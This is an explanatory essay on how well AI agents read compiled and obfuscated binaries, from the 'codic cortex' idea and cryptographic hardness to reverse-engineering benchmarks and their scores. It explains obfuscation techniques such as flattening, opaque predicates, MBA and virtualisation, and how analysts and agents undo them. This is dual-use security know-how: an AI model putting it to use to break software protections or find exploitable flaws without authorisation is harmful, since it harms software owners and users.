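# Can a highly capable AI read encrypted or obfuscated code? The limits of hiding programs

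## What is the claim, and what must one know to judge it?

People write computer programs as source code, which is text with named parts, a visible structure and comments for other readers. A processor runs machine code, also called a binary, which is a string of numeric instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source. Software companies often sell the binary and keep the source to themselves. Some also obfuscate, or scramble, the program before they ship it, and cryptographers have worked for decades on mathematical ways to hide programs. All these practices rely on the hidden form being much harder to read than source code. The claim in question is that a sufficiently capable AI could read encrypted or obfuscated machine code as easily as source code.

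That sentence combines three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an AI can read compiled code, which lacks the original names and comments but hasn't been deliberately disguised. A stronger claim includes ordinary obfuscation, which rewrites a program to confuse its reader but comes with no proof that the result is hard to read. *Obfuscation* (2026), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compares this practice to the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message by a fixed number of places, and says that people regularly break both. The strongest claim also includes code protected by cryptography. Such code may be encrypted, so that a computer cannot run it in the ordinary way until a key decrypts it. Or it may be cryptographically obfuscated, so that it runs as it is, but learning its hidden parts is provably as hard as solving some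 mathematical problem. An AI's ability to read every compiled program on a laptop would not be evidence for the strongest claim.

### A sense for code

An early version of the idea comes from a mailing-list message, *What is a codic cortex?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), who later became known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. The message described a component that would do for code what the visual cortex does for images. Yudkowsky argued that a human programmer reads a tic-tac-toe program line by line, works out what each line should do, and builds a logical argument about the whole. Unless the program is very small, the programmer loses track and ends up analysing a remembered summary of the code. An AI with a codic cortex would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, and would notice a missing safety check the way a person sees an edge. Yudkowsky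 suggested that one way to build this perception was to simulate each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. *Codic Cortex* (Schoon, 2001) took the idea to mean knowing what a piece of code does as intuitively as people recognise their mother's face.

Two years after the first message, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, extended the proposal to machine code. The new sense might interpret a simple teaching language, the language of the AI's own code, and finally "the native machine code of the AI's hardware". This is the mild claim, and there is a decent argument for it. People prefer source code because it resembles natural language and because they are bad at tracking many scattered details, and a machine need not share either limitation. The paper also proposes a test using two standard ways to compute the Fibonacci numbers,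 in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One is a recursive function, which calls itself, and the other is a plain loop. The test is whether the system could see both as the same piece of code, although the listings differ byte for byte.

But Yudkowsky did not expect such a sense to work on every program. One that handled all possible programs equally well would probably be a design error. In the visual system, only the first layer of the retina works on any pattern of light, and the rest relies on regularities of the ordinary world. A sense for code would similarly rely on regularities of ordinary programs, which obfuscation is meant to destroy.

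Critics attacked the idea from two sides. Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* accepted that computers do detailed bookkeeping much faster than people, but denied that this advantage extends to the hard part of programming, which is designing new concepts and understanding the program's subject. This objection has some force against Yudkowsky's larger hope of an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code, but less against the idea that an AI could read binaries, since much of that work is bookkeeping.

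The other line of criticism appears in *Sensory modality for code*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. The opening post proposed to find groups of instructions, replace each group with a box labelled by what it does, and then group the boxes, but its author did not know how to produce the labels. One commenter doubted that perception suits code at all, because an eye can treat a wall as a single surface when one square foot is much like the next, whereas a single altered bit can make a program crash or let an intruder in. Another expected such a sense to "hit hard theoretical limits fairly quickly", and imagined a one-way transform, "program shrouding with cryptographic guarantees", that turns intelligible programs into probably unintelligible ones. The reply was that a code sense need not cope with arbitrary programs, just as eyes do not cope with arbitrary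 images, since most code is human-style and only deliberate effort would obscure it, which is a sensible defence of the mild claim but means giving up the strongest one.

In 2026 the mild claim became a matter of public policy. Eden (2026), in *NHS goes to war against open source*, reported that NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, was preparing to close nearly all of its public code repositories. A senior technical person there had reportedly cited Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. Eden replied that hiding the source would achieve nothing, because such tools "are just as effective against closed-source". Infosecurity Magazine also wrote that the model can take a binary without names or comments, reconstruct plausible source and search it for flaws, and Anthropic itself reported success in reverse-engineering closed-source software.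 Earlier, FOSS Force's *AI Is Open Source's Big Moment* (2026) had acknowledged that opaque binaries once gave some practical security, but argued that this protection was eroding. Machine Design's *Will AI Replace Programmers?* quotes a matching claim about writing code, Elon Musk's prediction that programmers will stop coding because "the AI will just create the binary directly".

In *Closed source also has similar problems*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, nim-nim (2026) objected that the job takes more than pointing an AI agent at a disassembler, a tool that prints machine instructions in a readable notation. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), on the website of the security researcher Bruce Schneier, cautions that large language models do best on inputs that resemble their training data, which means widely used open-source software. Eden gives no measurements to support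 "just as effective", so settling the disagreement would require test results. The disagreement is about binaries and doesn't involve encryption.

### One function in three forms

A small example shows what each kind of hiding removes. Here is a function in the programming language C that returns 1 (yes) if the user types the right PIN and 0 (no) otherwise.

```c
/* Does this PIN open the staff door? */
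int door_opens(int pin) {
    return pin == 4931;
}
```

A compiler can turn this into twelve bytes for the x86-64 processors in most PCs. The bytes are on the left below in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation usually used for machine code, next to a disassembler's output and a plain explanation.

```
31 C0               xor  eax, eax    set the answer to 0
81 FF 43 13 00 00   cmp  edi, 4931   compare the input with 4931
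0F 94 C0            sete al          if they are equal, make the answer 1
C3                  ret              hand back the answer
```

The comment is gone, and so are the names `door_opens` and `pin`, unless the maker leaves names in a separate table for debugging. But all the logic remains, and the PIN is visible as `43 13`, which is 4931 in hexadecimal with its two bytes reversed. Decompilation, which reconstructs readable source-like code from machine code, would produce something like a function `f(a)` that tests whether `a` equals 4931. Nothing in the twelve bytes suggests a door, so the reader would have to guess that from the rest of the program.

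Larger programs lose more than names when compiled, because compilers also rearrange code. A good compiler may replace a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n+1)/2. The program still gives the same answers, but the compiled code no longer shows how the programmer calculated them. Wolfram observed in *A New Kind of Science* that decompiling normally works reliably only when the machine code is a fairly direct translation of the source, without extensive rearrangement or optimisation.

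Now encrypt the twelve bytes. A stream cipher stretches a secret key into a long run of random-looking bytes and flips each bit of the message wherever the run has a 1. If the run begins `9A 47 1E D3 05 B8 62 F1 2C 70 E9 56`, the door function becomes:

```
AB 87 9F 2C 46 AB 62 F1 23 E4 29 95
```

A processor can do nothing useful with this, and a reader can learn only the code's length from it. The byte `AB` appears twice, but it stands for `31` the first time and `13` the second. Anyone with the key can recover the machine code exactly, but not the comment or the names, which the compiler had already dropped.

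Without the key, whether the ciphertext determines the program depends on the program's length. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, but there are only 2^96 different strings of twelve bytes. So roughly four billion keys would decrypt the bytes above to the door function, and for any other PIN, roughly four billion keys would decrypt them to the same function with that PIN. However intelligent, an AI could not tell from these bytes alone which PIN is the real one. For a program of several kilobytes, almost certainly only one key produces anything that runs, so the ciphertext does determine the program, and the only protection is the computation needed to find that key.

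### Four senses of "understand"

Saying that an AI understands the door function could mean that it can predict outputs, such as 0 for the input 1234. It could also mean that the AI can explain the method, which is to compare the input with a fixed number, or that it can extract a hidden secret, here the PIN. Or it could mean that the AI can decide whether the program ever does a given thing, such as whether any input opens the door.

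With twelve bytes of plain machine code, a competent reader gets all four at once, but it is easy to have some without the others. Someone with only black-box access can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot see the code. That person can find the output for any input by running the program, and can extract a four-digit PIN by trying all ten thousand, without being able to explain anything about the method. Now suppose the programmer replaces the PIN with a long random password and stores only its hash, a fingerprint that is easy to compute from the password but designed to be hard to reverse. A reader of the source code can then explain every line and still not know the password. So the ability to read binaries "as easily as source" would not by itself let an AI extract everything in them.

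Deciding what a program will ever do is difficult for a different reason. A few lines of code can check the whole numbers one by one for a counterexample to an unproved statement of arithmetic, and stop if they find one. A beginner could explain the method, but anyone who knew whether the program ever stops would have settled the statement. A commenter in *Sensory modality for code* pointed out that properties such as security or halting do not in general have short proofs, and that many of them are undecidable if one assumes unlimited memory, which means that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program.

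Yudkowsky's 2002 paper has a scale for understanding code that mostly measures the ability to explain it. The optimising compiler is at the bottom because it transforms code without changing the algorithm, which Yudkowsky did not count as understanding. One step up, an AI would recognise what two stacks (stores that return the last item first) have in common when one is built as a linked list and the other as an array. The higher steps lead towards inventing algorithms. The scale does not cover recovering a password from its hash, and an AI at the top might be no closer to doing that than one in the middle.

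### Keys, growth and hard problems

A key is a number drawn at random from a range too large to search. Each extra bit doubles the range. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tested 10^18 of them every second would need around eleven trillion years to test them all. If the machine became a million times faster, adding twenty bits to the key would cancel the gain. An AI that only searched faster would therefore achieve very little. It would need a method of finding the key without searching the whole range.

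Designers set the difficulty with a security parameter, a number such as a key length that determines how much work an attacker must do. *Obfuscation* defines it as the logarithm of the time it takes to break the scheme and gives 100 or 120 as standard values, so an attack takes about 2^100 or 2^120 steps. Security depends on how the work grows as the parameter n increases. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of n, such as n^3. Exponential growth multiplies the work by a constant factor each time n rises by one, as 2^n does. Subexponential growth is slower than 2^(cn) for every c above 0, but in the cases of interest in cryptography it eventually exceeds every polynomial. Some definitions are narrower and require growth of at most 2^(n^c) with c below 1, which excludes 2^(n/log n), for example. Here, "subexponential" on its own has the broader meaning. The figures in the table are rounded.

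| Steps needed | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 (polynomial) | 10^6 | 6 × 10^7 | 10^12 |
| n^10 (polynomial) | 10^20 | 10^26 | 10^40 |
| 2^√n (subexponential) | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 2^n (exponential) | 10^30 | 3 × 10^120 | 2 × 10^3010 |

Computer scientists call a polynomial method "efficient", but it can take longer than a subexponential one. In the table, n^10 is larger than 2^√n at all three sizes, and it stays larger until n passes about 20,000. Exponents this large do arise, since *Obfuscation* puts the running time of the most rigorous obfuscation schemes somewhere above the tenth power of the security parameter. A subexponential attack need not ruin a scheme, because users can choose longer keys. The encryption system RSA relies on factoring being hard, and the number field sieve, the classic method for factoring large numbers, is subexponential. RSA users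 responded with keys of thousands of bits, where other ciphers use 128 or 256.

All this assumes that no better shortcut exists, and nobody has proved this for the ciphers in common use. Cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproven statements that no efficient method solves a given problem. They can often prove that anyone who broke a scheme could also solve the problem. The main evidence for the assumption itself is that many able people have tried to solve the problem and failed, so the strength of that evidence depends on who has tried.

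It is disputed whether computational hardness limits an AI at all. Pebblebed argues that it does. There are no theorems about intelligence, because nobody has defined it mathematically, but "hard" has a concrete meaning in the theory of computation, and if a problem has no efficient method, even a brilliant solver can't have one. *10 quick takes about AGI* answers that such results concern fully general methods, which must work on all instances of a problem as its size grows, and that some trick may still solve a particular instance. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments from growth rates ignore constant factors and extra resources, and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns.

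These replies seem right for tasks like scheduling or planning, where instances come from the real world and are full of structure that can be exploited. They are less convincing for a well-made cipher, because the designer chooses the instance and draws the key at random so that it has no pattern to exploit. The cipher therefore relies on the assumption that typical random instances are hard, which is stronger than assuming that some hard instances exist. An AI might still break such a cipher if someone was careless with the key or if the assumption is false.

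## How well can AI read ordinary compiled code?

All the instructions in an ordinary binary can be read without a key, as they could in the twelve-byte door function. But a real program has thousands or millions of them and hardly any names, which makes it hard to understand. Reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source, could always read such code, but slowly. Now AI agents do much of the reading. In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, a member of the hacking team Shellphish recalls noticing during a qualifying contest that everyone in the room had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, open instead of a decompiler. Codex was operating the decompiler for them.

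### How an agent works on a binary

An agent is a language model that can run other programs and read their output. To read compiled code, it mainly needs a disassembler, a decompiler, and a debugger, which lets it pause a running program and inspect the program's memory.

Suppose the door function is somewhere in the software that controls a building's locks, and the maker has removed every name. The agent might begin by listing the readable text in the binary, where it finds "Access denied". The decompiler shows which function uses that text, but only under a placeholder name. (Quesma gives `FUN_00130550` and `local_148` as examples.) This function prints the message whenever another function returns 0, so the agent decompiles that one and finds the comparison with 4931. It then traces back through the calls to see where the compared number comes from, and reaches code that reads a keypad.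 The agent also has to infer data types, because compiled code refers to a staff record only as bytes at fixed distances from some address. If the program treats the first four bytes as a number and passes a later part to a routine that compares text, the record probably holds a staff number and a name.

The agent now guesses that typing 4931 opens the door. It can run the program under the debugger, type the number and watch what the function returns. If the function returns 0, perhaps because the keypad code changes the number first, the agent must revise its guess. Popular AI (2026), in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*, considers this loop of guessing and testing the crucial change, since language models could already explain snippets of machine code years ago. ioma8 (2026), in *LLM assisted reverse engineering*, describes a strict version for agents that get stuck,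 in which the agent writes one hypothesis into a table, designs an experiment to settle it, records the result and repeats. ioma8, who has hacked hardware and software for two decades, reports finishing several projects in six months that would each have taken years by hand.

*Making Compiled Binaries Accessible to AI Coding Agents*, written by a toolmaker, reports that agents that were good with source code could not do the same with binaries "without significant infrastructure". Some of that infrastructure is now free. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes an open-source project, with over 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, that connects coding agents to decompilers such as IDA Pro and Ghidra.

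AI agents and people read binaries differently. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that human reverse engineers had analysed in an earlier study. On one of the programs, about 86% of a typical top human's function views were returns to a function that person had already seen, compared with about 8% for the three best models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. These models jumped around the program, read nearly all of it once and relied on their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In their best runs, they never used the tools for renaming functions or adding comments.

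Popular AI describes the decompiler's database, with its growing set of labels, as the agent's external memory, which doesn't fit this finding very well. Program size probably explains the difference. When Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real binaries, the output was too long for a context window of a million tokens (short pieces of text) for 1.9% of Linux system binaries and 39.1% of Windows applications. An agent working on a program that large has to choose what to read and keep notes.

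### SRE-Bench

A fair test needs programs the model has never seen, because a model that recognises a program can skip much of the analysis. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) had experts write 19 programs from scratch, which took more than 5,000 hours, and kept them private. The programs average about 17,000 lines of C, C++, Rust or Go. The resulting benchmark, SRE-Bench, has 262 binaries with six automatically graded tasks each. The team made the binaries by compiling the programs with different settings and adding protections against analysis to about half of the results. The researchers come from universities and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they test.

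The tasks require an agent to use what it has learned about a program rather than recover the original source code. One kind of program compresses files into a private format but cannot unpack them, so the agent must write a decompressor and restore six archives exactly. Another is a dungeon game with six secret behaviours, and the agent must submit a sequence of moves that triggers each one. For mock malware, the agent must write a cleanup tool that removes the infection and leaves the user's data alone. The agent must also learn to use the protocols of network programs and take over the built-in software of an invented microcontroller.

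A binary counts as solved only if the model completes all six tasks. The table gives the percentage of binaries solved when the companies ran their own models without safeguards or spending limits.

| Model | All 262 binaries, one attempt | Within four attempts | 128 unprotected binaries, one attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0 | 99.2 | 88.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1 | 98.1 | 85.2 | 100 |
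| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8 | 68.7 | 63.5 | 78.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9 | 61.8 | 53.9 | 64.8 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same figures for the company's two models, except for GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt score, which it lists as 55.9%. The figures are percentages of whole binaries, although OpenAI describes them as percentages of "tasks". Astra completed about 97% of the individual tasks.

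In the unprotected columns, which cover ordinary compiled code, the two best models solved all 128 binaries at least once in four attempts. But someone still has to identify the successful attempt. Over the whole benchmark, Astra produced both right and wrong answers for 69 binaries, and only the private grader could distinguish them. Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model could pick the right answer itself.

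With the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers, and limits of 500 steps and six hours, Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 binaries, largely because it refused many of the others on safety grounds. It solved 149 of the 181, averaging $13.50 and 18 minutes per binary. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $42.50 and 88 minutes, and solved under a third. The amount of reasoning also makes a large difference. In the companies' own runs, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of binaries at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum effort.

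Compiler optimisation barely changed the scores of the four strongest models in the public test, so Wolfram's observation that decompiling works reliably only when the compiler has not rearranged much does not seem to apply to these agents. The caution on Schneier's website, that language models do best on code resembling their training data, has more support. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all eight versions of a compressor adapted from the public program gzip, for about $2 and ten minutes each. It solved seven of eight versions of the benchmark's private compressor, for about $31 and 95 minutes each. But a private compressor of 1,100 lines cost even less than the gzip variant, so unfamiliar code is hard mainly when there is a lot of it. There is still some doubt about very large programs, because commercial software can run to millions of lines and nothing in SRE-Bench is near that size.

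Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reverse-engineered system components of an up-to-date phone and found that an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. This supports Eden's argument against relying on closed source, though one case isn't enough to prove it.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Researchers at the security company Intezer went further and used AI to write new source code for existing programs: the messaging app Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that Cisco's security researchers attribute to the hacking group Turla. According to *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026), they wanted code that was readable, resembled what a person would write, compiled without borrowed parts, and behaved identically to the original.

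The backdoor is the best documented of the three. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source, which compiled into a file with 1,072 functions, compared with 1,041 in the original. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's functions and rated the two files 92.8% similar. That score probably overstates the agents' success a little. Their 3,100 lines are too few for a thousand functions of ordinary length, so many of the matches are presumably standard code that the compiler adds to both files. Intezer called the score "a statement about shape" and checked behaviour separately, by comparing each rebuilt function with its original in a readable translation of the machine code.

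The Slack result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence that AI can read machine code. Slack's client is minified code, with names shortened and spacing removed, which is still much closer to source than machine code is. Its server runs on Slack's own computers, so the agents never saw that code and built a substitute from the documentation and observed network traffic. The rebuilt app worked well enough for the researchers to add a text-completion feature. The rebuilt Finder still has gaps, such as in handling files that exist only online. Intezer has not published the time or cost of any of the three projects.

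Game enthusiasts have a stricter standard, called matching decompilation. The aim is to write source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the published game. The door function shows how this works. Suppose an AI misreads the number and writes:

```c
int f(int a) { return a == 4930; }
```

With the original compiler and settings, this gives twelve bytes that match the original except for the fifth, which is `42` instead of `43`. The AI can see which instruction is wrong, correct it and compile again. Once all twelve bytes match, nobody needs to test the function, because identical bytes do the same thing for every input. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* calls having the original bytes as an answer key "the whole trick". The agent can work through a large program this way, one function at a time, without a person checking its work.

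The check rejects some correct code, because even a harmless difference, such as using another register for the same value, counts as a failure. It can also accept code that is written differently from the original. A longer version that says "if a equals 4931, return 1, otherwise return 0" would normally compile to the same twelve bytes, and so would a function with a misleading name. A perfect match therefore proves that the new source behaves like the original, but not that it is written the same way.

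TechSpot reports that decompilation projects for *GoldenEye 007*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and *Halo: Combat Evolved* all reached major milestones within a few weeks in autumn 2026. Volunteers had spent five or six years on many of these projects, and AI mostly helped finish the remaining work. A developer using 17 agents also rebuilt a playable version of a 2009 *Call of Duty* from its executable, although being playable is a much weaker standard than matching the original byte for byte.

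The SRE-Bench results fit the idea that success depends on whether an agent can check its work. An agent writing the missing decompressor can compress a file, unpack it and see whether it comes back unchanged. On those 64 binaries, about half of them protected, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 each solved 99.6% in a single attempt. The secret behaviours in the games give no message or sound when they happen, so it is harder for an agent to know whether it has succeeded. On the games, Astra averaged 68%, Opus 5.5 54% and Mythos 5.1 5%. Feedback is probably not the only reason for the gap between the two tasks, since Astra solved 91% of the games compiled from C but only 36% of those compiled from Rust.

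### The same task with and without source

None of these results tests whether AI can read compiled code "as easily as source", because the agents never had the source for comparison. Doria and colleagues ran that comparison. When an agent asked to see a function, it got the decompiler's reconstruction in the normal condition and the original source in the other. The model, instructions and tools stayed the same. Each of the nine models did both tasks five times in each condition. The researchers graded the written explanations on seven points, such as how one program generates its passwords.

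Across all nine models, source code raised the average score by 0.80 points on one program and 0.58 on the other. For the three best models, the gains were only 0.27 and 0.07, small enough that the researchers count the scores as practically equivalent. With source code, however, those three models looked at 65% of the first program's functions instead of 89%, and 33% of the second's instead of 73%. So they understood the binary about as well as the source, but had to read more of it, which uses more tokens and probably takes more time.

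Even that rests on limited evidence. Without the source code, the three models already averaged about 6.7 out of 7 points on the first program, so having it could hardly raise their scores. Both programs were small, and their source code had been public long enough that some models may have seen it in training. A comparison on large private programs might well show a bigger advantage from having the source.

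The same three models read the binaries about as well as the ten best human analysts. The models averaged between 6.0 and 6.8 points on each program, while the analysts averaged 6.7 on one and 5.5 on the other. The models took about 11 minutes per program, and the analysts took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second.

The weaker models seem to have had more trouble finding and assembling the relevant code than coping with its missing names. On the first program, the six open-weight models (those whose makers publish them for download) gained 2.73 points when the researchers put the entire decompiled program into the prompt, so that the models no longer had to operate any tools. One of them, Gemma 4, rose from 3.2 to 6.8. Giving the six models real source code through the tools had raised their scores by only 0.67 points. However, putting the program in the prompt also changed how the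 code was laid out, which may explain part of the gain.

SRE-Bench partly tests the effect of symbols (the optional table of names) on larger programs, because half of its unprotected binaries kept them. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the benchmark's host page, reports that this information "substantially improves performance", but its results do not include Astra. In the public test by Spence and colleagues, removing the symbols lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71%, and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 10% to 15%. Astra averaged about 5.4 out of six with or without symbols, so at least on these tasks, the best model no longer depended on the names.

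### What compilation destroys

An AI can do well without the original names, but it can only supply plausible replacements for them. Sometimes that is easy. For example, a program that divides a number by 86,400 is almost certainly converting seconds into days, and any competent reader would label the result correctly. But an AI can't tell from the door program why the PIN is 4931, or whether someone meant to change it before the software shipped.

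The most serious loss is the programmer's intent. If a payment program rejects every amount above 10,000, the binary shows the limit, but the source might have included a comment giving the reason, such as a law, a contract or a programmer's caution. People need to know the reason to maintain the program or to judge whether odd behaviour is a mistake. Compilation can also drop whole pieces of a project, such as its tests and the code for other kinds of computer, and no reader can recover these from the binary.

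These losses matter much less to someone looking for security flaws. Spence and colleagues point out that an agent can identify a vulnerability without recovering the original names, types or source code. The binary can also be more useful to read than the source, because it is what the computer runs. For example, Quesma added backdoors to open-source programs, compiled them without symbols and asked AI agents to find the changes. Reading the projects' public source would not have revealed the backdoors.

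## Does scrambling code stop an AI from reading it?

Before shipping a program, many software makers run it through an obfuscator, which scrambles the code without changing what it does. Promon, which sells such protection, counts banks and financial-technology firms among its users, and malware authors use the same tools to avoid detection. Because this is ordinary obfuscation, the file still contains everything the processor needs to run the program.

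### Four ways to scramble a program

Control-flow flattening hides the order of the steps. The obfuscator cuts a function into blocks, puts them side by side in one loop, and uses a variable to choose which block runs next. The door function, which returns 1 for the PIN 4931, could become:

```c
int f(int a) {
    int r = 0, next = 7;
    while (next != 0) {
        switch (next) {
            case 3: r = 1; next = 0; break;
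            case 7: next = (a == 4931) ? 3 : 0; break;
        }
    }
    return r;
}
```

Block 7 runs first and compares the PIN. If the PIN matches, block 3 runs next and sets the answer to 1. This order is easy to see with two blocks, but a decompiler's output no longer shows it when there are several hundred blocks and the program calculates their numbers as it runs.

An opaque predicate is a condition whose result is fixed but hard to see. For any whole number a, a × (a + 1) is even, because one of two consecutive numbers must be even. A test for whether the product is odd therefore always fails, and the obfuscator can add any amount of junk code that would run only if the test passed. The junk never runs, but a reader who doesn't realise this has to analyse it anyway.

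Virtualisation changes the program most. The obfuscator invents its own instruction set, translates a function into it, and ships the translation with an interpreter. The interpreter fetches each instruction and passes it to a routine, called a handler, that carries it out. A disassembler shows only the interpreter, so the reader must work out what every handler does before decoding the function. The obfuscator can also virtualise the interpreter, which puts one virtual machine inside another.

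The remaining technique, mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA), makes simple calculations look complicated by combining arithmetic with operations on single bits. XOR gives 1 wherever two numbers have different bits, and AND gives 1 wherever both bits are 1. With these, an obfuscator can replace x + y using the identity

x + y = (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y)

This is how people add on paper, but in base 2. XOR adds each column without carrying, AND marks the columns that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one column to the left. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. Their XOR is 110, or 6, and their AND is 001, or 1. The formula gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, which equals 5 + 3.

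The new expression still contains a plus sign, so the obfuscator can apply the same rule to it:

x + y = ((x XOR y) XOR 2(x AND y)) + 2((x XOR y) AND 2(x AND y))

For 5 and 3, the two parts are now 6 and 2, or 110 and 010. Their XOR is 4, their AND is 2, and 4 + 2 × 2 is again 8. The single addition became four operations after the first round and ten after the second. Each further round roughly doubles the length, so ten rounds give an expression with 3,070 operations that still just adds two numbers. But the same pieces recur, so a reader who calculates each piece once needs only 31 operations. Real obfuscators mix many identities, which makes the repetition harder to spot.

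### How analysts undo it

Analysts could reverse much of this obfuscation before language models existed, for example by applying the identities backwards. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) describes GooMBA, a tool that shortens MBA expressions. It then uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying given conditions, to confirm that the short version always equals the long one.

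Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. The analyst's tool feeds in an unknown value, a, and records what must be true of a for the program to take each branch. At the opaque predicate, it uses a solver to look for a value of a that makes a × (a + 1) odd. No such value exists, so the tool can delete the junk code.

Running the program and watching what it does is often easier. A recording of the flattened door function lists the blocks in the order they ran, which is what flattening hid. An analyst can also ignore the form of an expression, collect its outputs for some inputs and search for a short formula that fits them. For the expression with 3,070 operations, x + y would be among the first formulas to try, so the nesting doesn't protect against this method. But a recording covers only the parts of the program that ran.

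Virtualisation resists analysis longer because the original machine code never reappears, even while the program runs. *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators* (Rolles, 2009) pointed this out and gave a way around it. Methods have improved since, and *Pushan* (Sudhir, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes one that doesn't require recording the program as it runs. Virtualised code is often too long for a language model's input. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) reports a small model that is 99.8% accurate at labelling the parts of the interpreter that runs the virtualised code, but identifying those parts is only the first step in decoding the program.

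### BinDeobfBench

The largest test of language models on scrambled binaries is BinDeobfBench, from *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* It uses six kinds of obfuscation: flattening, opaque predicates, MBA, fake branches (bogus control flow), swapping instructions for equivalent ones, and splitting simple assignments into several steps. It excludes virtualisation. Applying all 63 possible combinations to 2,092 short C and C++ programs, for four processor types and four levels of compiler optimisation, gave about 2.1 million programs. The paper tested models on samples of 500 functions.

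Each model received a decompiler's version of a scrambled function and had to return a clean one. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Two small specialized models were also tested. ReCopilot was trained on many kinds of binary analysis but not on deobfuscation, and ChatDEOB was trained on pairs of scrambled and clean code.

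The researchers scored the code on how closely its wording matched the original function, how well it kept the function's meaning, how simple it was, and how much effort it would take to read. The table gives the scores for meaning as percentages.

| Obfuscation | Scrambled code, untouched | DeepSeek-R1 | ChatDEOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake branches | 71.0 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Swapped instructions | 86.2 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
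| Flattening | 68.2 | 72.2 | 74.0 |
| MBA | 73.7 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| Opaque predicates | 70.0 | 63.1 | 80.1 |
| Split assignments | 60.8 | 57.4 | 85.0 |
| All six together | – | 62.9 | 58.3 |

The first column shows a limitation of the measure. Scrambled code does exactly what the original does, so a true test of meaning would give it 100%. Decompiled code usually cannot run, so the score instead combines a language model's judgement of similarity with the overlap in features such as function calls and parameters. On average, DeepSeek-R1's output scored slightly lower than code that no model had processed.

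DeepSeek-R1 cut the estimated effort of reading the code by two-thirds, almost to the level of the original functions. The semantic scores don't show whether it sometimes did so by removing something important.

Specialised training helped most against single techniques, where ChatDEOB averaged 78.2% and ReCopilot 74.2%, compared with 69.7% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When all six techniques were combined, ChatDEOB and ReCopilot each lost about 20 points, while DeepSeek-R1 lost only seven and overtook both. So a model trained to reverse familiar patterns does well until those patterns overlap, when reasoning becomes more useful. Older tools handle an even narrower range of obfuscation. The rule-based tool D810 matched 83% of the original wording on flattening alone, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-R1, but it could not handle combinations.

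These results are weak evidence of what the best AI of late 2026 can do, because the models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and had to rewrite each function from its text, without running anything.

### What changes when an agent can use tools

In April 2026, *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* argued that agents would probably fail on obfuscated binaries because models rely on patterns seen in training. SRE-Bench is a good test of this. Its protected programs use more than ten techniques, including virtualisation and encrypted text, and over half of the techniques have no public implementation, according to Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), which uses the benchmark's original name. In the August results, protection roughly halved the success rates.

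That gap almost disappeared for the best newer model. In OpenAI's own runs, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.7% of the unprotected binaries in one attempt, and its overall score implies that it solved about 87% of the rest, nearly all of which are protected. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 85% on the unprotected binaries to about 79% on the rest, and GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 64% to about 48%. These runs had no spending limits, so they show that models can overcome the protections but not how much doing so costs.

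Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* gives prices for reading scrambled code, though with an older model. In April 2026 the lab's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover a password from a small program that they had scrambled in 21 ways with Tigress, an academic obfuscator. The model had a disassembler and could write scripts, but could not run the program.

| Protection | Password recovered? | Cost | Minutes |
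|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | $0.43 | 2 |
| MBA | yes | $0.47 | 2 |
| Flattening | yes | $1.27 | 7 |
| Virtualisation | yes | $6.00 | 25 |
| Flattening and MBA, strongest settings | yes | $6.60 | 35 |
| Virtualisation applied twice | no | about $6 | stopped |

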